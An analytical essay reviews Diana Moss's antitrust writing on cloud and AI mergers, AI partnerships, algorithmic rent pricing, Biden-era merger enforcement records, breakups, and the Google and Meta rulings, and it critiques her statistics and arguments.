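Generative AI became a more prominent concern in *Is Merger Enforcement Keeping Up With the Cloud?* (Moss, 2024), a March article that drew on the FTC's summary of comments the agency had received. Generative AI models use enormous amounts of computing, which their developers mostly rent from cloud providers, so more competition among providers should lower the price of building and running AI.

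Providers can weaken that competition by charging customers to move their data out, giving discounts to those who commit to a minimum level of spending, or writing software licenses that make it expensive to run a program on a rival's cloud. If an AI developer stores 10,000 terabytes with a provider that charges $50 per terabyte to take data out, leaving costs $500,000. The developer would switch only if a rival's offer saved it more than that. Amazon and Google have accused Microsoft of using its licenses to restrict customers in Britain.

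Moss wrote that the cloud market's HHI of 1,700 was "just below the highly concentrated level". This was true only because the agencies had just lowered that threshold from 2,500, in their 2010 guidelines, to 1,800, in the 2023 Merger Guidelines. In the 2023 guidelines, they also restored the 1992 presumption against mergers that raise the index by more than 100 points and leave it above 1,800.

At 2022 market shares, if Amazon bought a cloud provider with 2% of the market, the HHI would rise by 2 × 32 × 2 = 128, to 1,823. That would trigger the new presumption but would have fallen far short of the old one. If Google bought IBM's cloud business, the HHI would rise by only 60, to 1,755, still below the new threshold.

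The lower threshold is much less useful for reviewing purchases of AI start-ups. If Amazon bought a company that develops models but sells no cloud computing, the cloud HHI would not change, because the company has no share of that market. For such deals the agencies would need the parts of the guidelines that don't depend on cloud shares. Moss pointed to those on buying potential rivals, limiting competitors' access to things they need, entrenching a dominant position, and making serial acquisitions. She also thought that partnerships and partial ownership could raise concerns, because companies that share information or profits may compete less hard.

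### AI acquisitions and partnerships

Moss counted AI deals directly in her October 2024 report. Her search covered the largest cloud providers and companies that specialize in AI, adding Qualcomm, Meta, Intel, Nvidia and the customer-service software company Genesys. Together, these companies made almost 280 AI-related acquisitions from 2005 to 2023. The pace picked up around 2011 and peaked around 2018–19, four or five years after overall acquisitions by the five largest digital ecosystems had peaked.

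Moss described cloud and AI as a "flywheel" in which demand for each increases demand for the other. AI developers need the cloud's computing power, and cloud companies use AI to automate and improve what they sell. In a survey she cited, almost half of companies were already using generative AI services from a public cloud, and nearly 40% were experimenting with them. By then she put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 31%, Microsoft's at 25% and Google's at 11%, for an HHI of 1,750. She presented these as US shares, but the chart she cited shows worldwide shares. The figures also date from early 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centers, so they may be a poor guide to the market now.

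The acquisition count peaked about three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so most of these purchases involved earlier kinds of AI and are a limited guide to today's industry. Large companies increasingly used other kinds of deals, so the later decline in acquisitions doesn't show that they lost interest in controlling AI businesses. In a "reverse acqui-hire", a large company hires a start-up's leaders and often licenses its technology, leaving the start-up formally independent. A database search for acquisitions could easily miss these deals. In 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked DOJ and the FTC to scrutinize them and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

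Partnerships are the larger omission. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers in return for equity and various rights over them, and the developers had committed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such arrangements could make it harder for developers to switch providers, affect other companies' access to computing and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. The staff did not find that any of the partnerships was illegal.

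Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that these relationships most likely reflect an efficient division of labor. Platforms specialize in money and computing, and developers in models and applications, so a start-up can build a large model without first building data centers. Barnett therefore objects to preemptive regulation. Jing, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, thinks the apparent rivalry among AI companies conceals the risk that investments and partnerships between the largest companies could weaken their incentives to compete.

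Barnett's argument explains well why cloud companies and AI developers work together. It is less convincing as a defense of any particular term, such as exclusivity, because the partners could often get the same benefits without it. Later developments give him some support. OpenAI has added Oracle and Amazon as suppliers after years of depending on Microsoft, and Anthropic has taken money from both Amazon and Google. But OpenAI and Anthropic are among the industry's most sought-after customers, and a smaller developer may have much less power to negotiate.

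Moss noted in 2024 that antitrust agencies were investigating AI chips and cloud providers' stakes in AI developers, and she named OpenAI as an emerging powerful player. No statement by her from 2025 or 2026 on AI partnerships, chips or data centers is readily available.

### Pricing software

AI could also reduce competition without a merger. In 2019 Moss listed AI-driven pricing, which might help competitors coordinate, among the concerns about technology companies. Her 2024 count of digital antitrust cases includes one on "algorithmic collusion", presumably the suit that DOJ and several states filed that August against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords.

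The government alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, and that its software used the data to recommend prices to all of them. A landlord would normally hesitate to raise rents for fear that tenants would move to the building next door, but that fear is weaker if the neighboring landlord follows recommendations from the same program. Antitrust law generally requires some kind of agreement, however, and landlords who buy the same software haven't necessarily agreed on anything. DOJ proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would restrict RealPage's use of competitors' private data.

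### "Bug" or "feature"

In June 2023, Moss had little doubt that the low challenge rate reflected weak merger control, which she called "a serious competition concern." She described merger enforcement as the "first line of defense" against dominant companies. Sixteen months later, she asked whether the low rate was a "bug" or a "feature".

If the small number of challenges is a bug, the agencies failed to stop mergers that helped companies build market power, and the country needs better merger control. If it is a feature, the agencies examined the deals and were right to allow them, because few challenges may be normal in a young, innovative industry. Moss thought this was probably one reason the United States had overtaken Europe in digital technology. She added that the second view would put more pressure on monopoly law to deal with companies that became dominant anyway.

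Her evidence fits either reading. The agencies issued second requests in 25% of digital reviews, compared with about 20% across all sectors, so they weren't ignoring these deals. They may have looked closely and found no harm, or found harm that they didn't expect to prove in court. The second possibility became more plausible after the government brought three major digital merger cases in 2022 and lost them all, though the losses could also mean that those mergers were harmless. Moss's wider data show that markups rose and the entry of new companies slowed in the digital sector between 1980 and 2016, but also that digital companies have been more productive than others.

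The 15% benchmark is also a poor guide to how many digital deals the agencies should have challenged. It includes industries such as hospitals, where two direct competitors in the same city may try to merge, and mergers of that kind are the easiest to challenge. Technology companies more often buy businesses in adjacent markets. Enforcers who were equally vigilant in every industry would probably challenge fewer of these deals under existing law, although Moss would reply that the law makes them too hard to challenge.

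Between the two reports, Moss moved from AAI to PPI, which is friendlier to the technology companies. The move might have influenced her tone, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in March 2024, when she was already at PPI, she was still complaining that merger enforcement was "on the back burner".

Moss expected the FTC's case against Meta, Facebook's parent, to be a "telling verdict" on whether the agencies should have challenged its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025 because the judge found that the FTC hadn't proved the company was a monopoly at the time of the trial. He didn't decide whether the purchases had harmed competition when Facebook made them. Answering that would require studies of how prices, quality and innovation changed after individual deals closed. Moss has asked the agencies to commission such studies.

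## Arguments about what antitrust should do

Whether the agencies challenged too few digital mergers depends partly on what harm antitrust should prevent. In *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement*, Moss (2026) compared the two schools that have dominated this argument and defended a third approach between them.

### Three positions

The Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, changed US antitrust policy from the 1970s onward. They thought that efficient newcomers would soon displace a company with market power, and that government intervention therefore usually did more harm than good. Their best-known book is Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Moss argues that enforcers and judges under their influence looked almost entirely at short-term prices and accepted companies' promises of cost savings with little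 proof. She blames them for the airline mergers that left four big US carriers, and for the acquisitions that made Monsanto dominant in seeds. Bork's son defended the school's consumer welfare standard in RealClearMarkets' *One Easy Way to Address the Affordability Issue* (2026), describing it as one of the most consumer-friendly policies ever.

The anti-monopoly school has wider aims. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, says it regards "concentrations of power as a danger to freedom". Barry Lynn, who heads the Open Markets Institute, says competition policy exists mainly to protect democracy and individual liberties. According to Moss, the school would replace the consumer welfare standard with bright-line tests, such as a limit on market share. A merger or practice that failed a test would be illegal without proof of its effects. Hovenkamp (2026), a law professor at Cornell,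 doubts that lower concentration would reduce companies' political influence, because even small firms can lobby together through trade associations. This argument is probably right about lobbying, but it doesn't cover power a company holds by itself, such as control over what its users see.

Moss's position, which she calls center-left or "post-Chicago", keeps the consumer welfare standard but reads it to include quality, variety and innovation as well as price. She thinks the anti-monopoly school made a basic mistake by accepting Chicago's narrow version of the standard and then rejecting the standard for being narrow. Her evidence is that the Obama administration stopped six large mergers, including AT&T–T-Mobile and Anthem–Cigna, without abandoning the standard. This shows that the standard allows tough enforcement against mergers of close rivals, but it is much weaker evidence about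 digital mergers, where the buyer and the target often don't compete yet.

The approaches can lead to different results, as with a plan that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2019. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, it would bar platforms with more than $25 billion in annual revenue from selling their own goods in competition with the platform's other sellers. Suppose independent sellers on Amazon charge $13 for a pack of batteries, Amazon introduces its own at $10, and the others cut their price to $11. Warren's rule would still make Amazon stop selling its own batteries there. Under the consumer welfare standard, a court would probably allow the sales, because buyers pay less and the rivals are still in business. If Amazon instead hid its rivals' listings until they gave up, and then charged $14, its conduct would be prohibited under both approaches.

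Supporters of Warren's rule can reply that the sellers depend on a competitor that sets their terms and sees their sales. They can also argue that by the time prices rise, the rivals may be gone. The disagreement is largely about how reliably courts can spot harm to competition early enough to stop it.

Moss thinks bright-line tests miss harmful conduct below the threshold and ban harmless conduct above it. She also criticizes enforcers for pressing Amazon to drop its purchase of iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, and says they overlooked new competitors and iRobot's failing finances. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, almost two years after the deal collapsed. But the European Commission was concerned that Amazon might make it harder for rival vacuums to sell on its marketplace, which is an argument about the deal's likely effects. If opposing the deal was a mistake, enforcers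 can make the same mistake under the consumer welfare standard.

### Her proposals

The July 2026 paper starts with four principles: read the consumer welfare standard broadly, presume that mergers of competitors in concentrated markets are illegal, apply antitrust to labor and other inputs as well as consumer goods, and be skeptical of claimed efficiencies. Moss then proposes six reforms:

1. Write the full consumer welfare standard into law.
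2. Add a presumption against vertical mergers.
3. Reduce the burden of proof on plaintiffs.
4. Demand much stronger evidence of efficiencies, including reports after the merger showing that consumers benefited.
5. Revise the guidance on merger remedies to reflect past failures.
6. Concentrate expertise on sectors such as food, health care and energy in one agency each.

Several of these would change the law a lot, and they put Moss closer to the anti-monopoly school than her rhetoric suggests. Companies can in principle rebut a presumption, unlike a bright-line test. But she writes that no efficiencies defense "could possibly have saved the day" for the mergers that Obama's officials stopped, so in those cases the difference is small. She doesn't specify what would trigger the presumption against vertical mergers. It would cover many harmless deals unless it had a threshold, and setting one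 would require the kind of line-drawing she criticizes.

Moss opposes three bills that the anti-monopoly school supports, on digital platforms, health care, and groceries and meatpacking. She argues that they set arbitrary thresholds, could force hasty sales to unsuitable buyers, and leave unclear how they would fit with existing antitrust law. The version of the platform bill that she cites expired when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023.

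### The Biden record

In *Taking Stock of Merger Enforcement Under the Biden Administration*, Moss (2024) compared five administrations using the agencies' annual reports. Most of her data ended in fiscal 2022. Relative to the number of deals assigned for review, Biden's enforcers made companies abandon or restructure mergers at the highest rate in 30 years. They also litigated injunctions to block mergers at a record rate, but won about 55% of those cases, below the average of about 62%.

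In *"Anti-Monopoly" Antitrust Enforcement*, Moss (2026) used data through 2024 to put the Biden administration's win rate at 63%, which she called about average, compared with 80% under Obama. The administration's results had therefore improved since her first report. In the July paper, however, she describes Biden's rate as average but also says his enforcers had the lowest ratio of wins to injunctions. These claims contradict each other because that ratio is the win rate.

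The number of cases is also very small. Moss puts litigated injunctions below 1.6% of deals assigned for review, which is fewer than 19 cases in four years at the 2022 pace of 291 deals a year. If there were 16 cases, a 63% win rate would mean ten wins. A government with an 80% chance of winning each case would still win ten or fewer about 8% of the time. The Obama administration's 80% rate also comes from a small sample. The gap may be real, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

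A win rate is a poor measure of success in any case, because it depends on which cases the agencies choose. An agency that wins 8 of 10 cases has a better rate than one that wins 10 of 16, but it blocks fewer mergers. Moss is more persuasive about the reasons for particular losses. Courts rejected the government's theories in three cases:

| Merger | What the government feared |
|---|---|
| Meta–Within | Meta would no longer enter virtual-reality fitness apps as a competitor |
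| UnitedHealth–Change Healthcare | UnitedHealth could disadvantage insurers that used Change's claims platform |
| Microsoft–Activision | Microsoft would withhold Activision's games from rivals |

The agencies did better against mergers between direct competitors, stopping JetBlue from buying Spirit and Kroger from buying Albertsons. In *Assessing the State of Affairs in FTC/DOJ Merger Enforcement*, Dubrow found the same difference in results between traditional and novel theories. Moss worries that the losses will encourage similar mergers and discourage future enforcers from challenging them. That is plausible, though an agency that never tests a novel theory also leaves companies free to do such deals. The pattern is also awkward for her own proposal on vertical mergers, which would help the government win the kind of case she faults Biden's officials for bringing.

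Moss also argues that the focus on technology drew resources away from consumer goods and services. The rate at which companies abandoned mergers was 8 points below the all-sector average in food and gas stations and 6 points below in insurance, but 2 points above in hospitals. But these numbers don't show where the agencies spent their time. Food companies may have proposed fewer bad mergers, or the agencies may have sued instead, as they did with Kroger.

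### The anti-monopoly reply

The anti-monopoly school's supporters claimed much more success. An attorney at the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said the agencies had "successfully blocked a record number of deals" in two years. Covington's *Biden Antitrust Agencies Bring Fewer Merger Enforcement Actions* (2023) disputed this. Khan's FTC said that it and the DOJ had taken 50 merger enforcement actions in fiscal 2022, the most in over 20 years. Moss replied that those actions represented 17% of the deals assigned for review, compared with 22% in 2001.

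Most of the statistical evidence contradicts the idea of a general surge in enforcement. Crane (2025) found that Biden's enforcers did not increase antitrust enforcement and were less rigorous than earlier administrations in many ways. Quillian and Rutherford (2025), in *Biden-Era M&A Data Shows Continuity, Not Revolution*, reached a similar conclusion about mergers. But Moss's own figures give the Liberties Project some support, since they show record rates of abandoned deals and litigated injunctions. The law professor Steven Salop, whom she cites, thinks Biden's policy was mainly post-Chicago in practice. If he is right, the record isn't a clean test of anti-monopoly ideas, and Moss can't blame the anti-monopoly school for the losses if she also credits her own school with the wins.

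Deterrence is harder to assess because mergers that are never proposed don't appear in the agencies' reports. Khan argued while in office that executives had begun to consider antitrust risk before proposing deals. Moss said in 2024 that her analysis didn't measure deterrence, but two years later she wrote that the data support the idea that Biden's policy "temporarily discouraged" harmful mergers. The data don't show that the policy discouraged such mergers or that any effect was temporary. Testing the claim would require an estimate of how many harmful deals companies would have proposed without the policy.

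The school's best evidence comes from monopoly cases. Biden's DOJ won the Google search case, which it inherited from the first Trump administration. It also filed and tried the case over Google's advertising technology, which the government won in April 2025, and brought the Live Nation case, which the states later took to a jury verdict. In her 2026 papers, Moss discusses the search case and the FTC's pending case against Amazon but leaves out the advertising case, which makes the record look worse than it was. However, these wins relied on existing monopoly law, so they also support her view that enforcers can do a lot without replacing the consumer welfare standard.

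### Breakups

Moss was skeptical of breaking up technology companies well before she joined PPI. In October 2019, seven months after Warren announced her plan, she published *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article on such proposals, in the *Antitrust Source*. According to the American Antitrust Institute's introduction to the article, her main objections were that courts had rarely ordered breakups, that earlier breakups involved very different companies, and that supporters of the new proposals hadn't compared costs with benefits. She preferred a "portfolio" of antitrust, some regulation, and technical standards that let competing services work together.

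By 2024 her main concern was that network effects and economies of scale might survive a breakup. Suppose a court splits a social network of 100 million people into companies with 60 million and 40 million users. If the two networks can't exchange messages, new users can reach more people on the larger one and users of the smaller one have a reason to switch, so the market could end up with a single company again. Moss acknowledged evidence that the 1984 breakup of AT&T increased innovation. But the telephone companies it created had to connect calls to one another, so customers could still reach everyone. This suggests that her technical standards could be used to make a breakup work, as well as in place of one.

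Kwoka and Valletti, in *Breaking Up Consummated Mergers and Dominant Firms*, are more optimistic about breakups. They identify many successful ones, most of them in regulated industries or carried out voluntarily, and argue that a breakup is much more likely to work than conduct rules. Companies that choose to split can pick the parts that separate most easily, so court-ordered breakups may not work as well. Moss largely agrees that conduct rules are weak, and she wants a court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. Her later request to split Ticketmaster itself fits less well with her argument that markets can tip back.

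The October 2024 report ended with three proposals. Moss wanted the next administration to convene an expert commission on competition in the digital sector. She asked the agencies to study the effects of past digital mergers, including ones they had investigated but not challenged, and to publish guidance on remedies for mergers and monopolies. None appears to have been adopted, and in July 2026 she was still asking for the guidance on merger remedies. The closest thing to it was a May 2025 statement in which the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, explained when he would accept merger settlements.

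### The Google and Meta rulings

After winning the search case, DOJ asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share data with rivals and follow detailed rules for ten years. Moss set out her objections in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Antitrust Remedies and U.S. v. Google* (2025). She supported a ban on contracts that made Google the default search engine but doubted that a suitable buyer for Chrome existed, because Microsoft or a major AI company would raise antitrust concerns and a smaller buyer might fail. In an earlier case, a regional grocer bought more than 100 stores that Albertsons and Safeway had to sell, then left the market, and the stores went back to Albertsons.

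She also thought a ban on sharing revenue could hurt small browser makers, and that requiring Google to give notice of its AI deals would strain the agencies. DOJ had originally wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies.

Judge Amit Mehta's ruling in September 2025 mostly matched what Moss wanted. In *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, Moss (2025) wrote that Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data, but let it keep Chrome and continue paying companies to feature its search engine.

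Generative AI influenced the ruling. Mehta included Google's Gemini app in the ban on exclusive contracts, which makes it harder for Google to repeat its search strategy with AI. He shortened the ten-year term because "GenAI technologies are breaking barriers seemingly at light speed", and he considered how sharing data would affect incentives to innovate. He saw AI companies as more serious challengers to Google than traditional search engines had been for years.

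ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) also endorsed the decision not to order a breakup. But the ruling fits poorly with Moss's earlier work, because she has long criticized conduct rules and this remedy consists almost entirely of them. In April she wrote that such remedies "invariably" include protection against retaliation. The judge declined to add any, and Moss reported this without objecting. Her position makes sense if a sale of Chrome would have been even worse, but that is a prediction about a buyer nobody had chosen. The remedy was on appeal in July 2026, according to her paper.

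The Meta case did less to answer her questions, because the court ruled against the FTC without deciding whether the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases had harmed competition. The agency appealed in January 2026. The result does support her 2024 warning that undoing mergers long afterward is an ineffective way to protect competition, since the market had changed so much by the time of the trial.

### Political interference

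In *Weaponizing Antitrust and Regulation Will Hurt US Consumers* (August 2025), Moss accused the second Trump White House of rewarding companies that sought its favor and punishing perceived enemies. A company that can get a merger approved through political connections has less reason to fix the deal's effects on competition, and consumers are worse off as a result.

Moss had good reason to worry about political interference. In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. That July, DOJ fired two senior antitrust officials after a dispute over its settlement of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, and one of them, Roger Alford, later said publicly that lobbyists had corrupted the process. But Moss overstated the case when she wrote that independent enforcers had made these decisions "at all other times." In 1971 President Nixon ordered DOJ to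 drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. It is also much harder to establish that political interference has raised prices than that it happened.

### The cost of living

Moss has become more confident that market power explains high prices. *Can Antitrust Be Doing More to Protect Consumers?* (Moss 2024) attributed high prices in the main consumer sectors to several causes. In an article for Washington Monthly, she called market power "a major factor". By October 2026, she described declining competition as central to the problem in *The Affordability Crisis, Antitrust, and Consumer Anxiety* (Moss 2026).

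Her July paper cites research linking weak enforcement to higher markups and wider inequality. It also reports that mergers in food, health care and transportation rose about 30% "year-over-year" from 2009 to 2024. Growth of 30% every year would be a fiftyfold increase in 15 years, so she must mean something else, perhaps an average of very uneven annual changes. The period also starts in a recession year, when companies proposed few mergers.

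Even a correct merger count wouldn't show how much market power adds to prices. If the average markup over cost rose from 20% to 25%, prices would rise by about 4%. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between early 2020 and late 2025, so most of that increase probably had other causes. Market power could matter much more in particular markets, such as a city with one hospital system, and it can keep prices high after inflation slows.

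Moss and the anti-monopoly school largely agree on this subject. Kelloway and Vaheesan, in *The Fight Over Affordability*, blame corporate pricing power for high prices and want stronger antitrust enforcement, along with public investment and higher wages. *Food Price Narratives*, an article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, disputes this explanation for food, arguing that inflation-adjusted US food prices have almost always trended downward. This is a fair objection to the claim that consolidation made food more expensive than it used to be. But prices can fall and still be too high if farming and processing costs fell faster, so researchers would need to compare prices with costs in each market.
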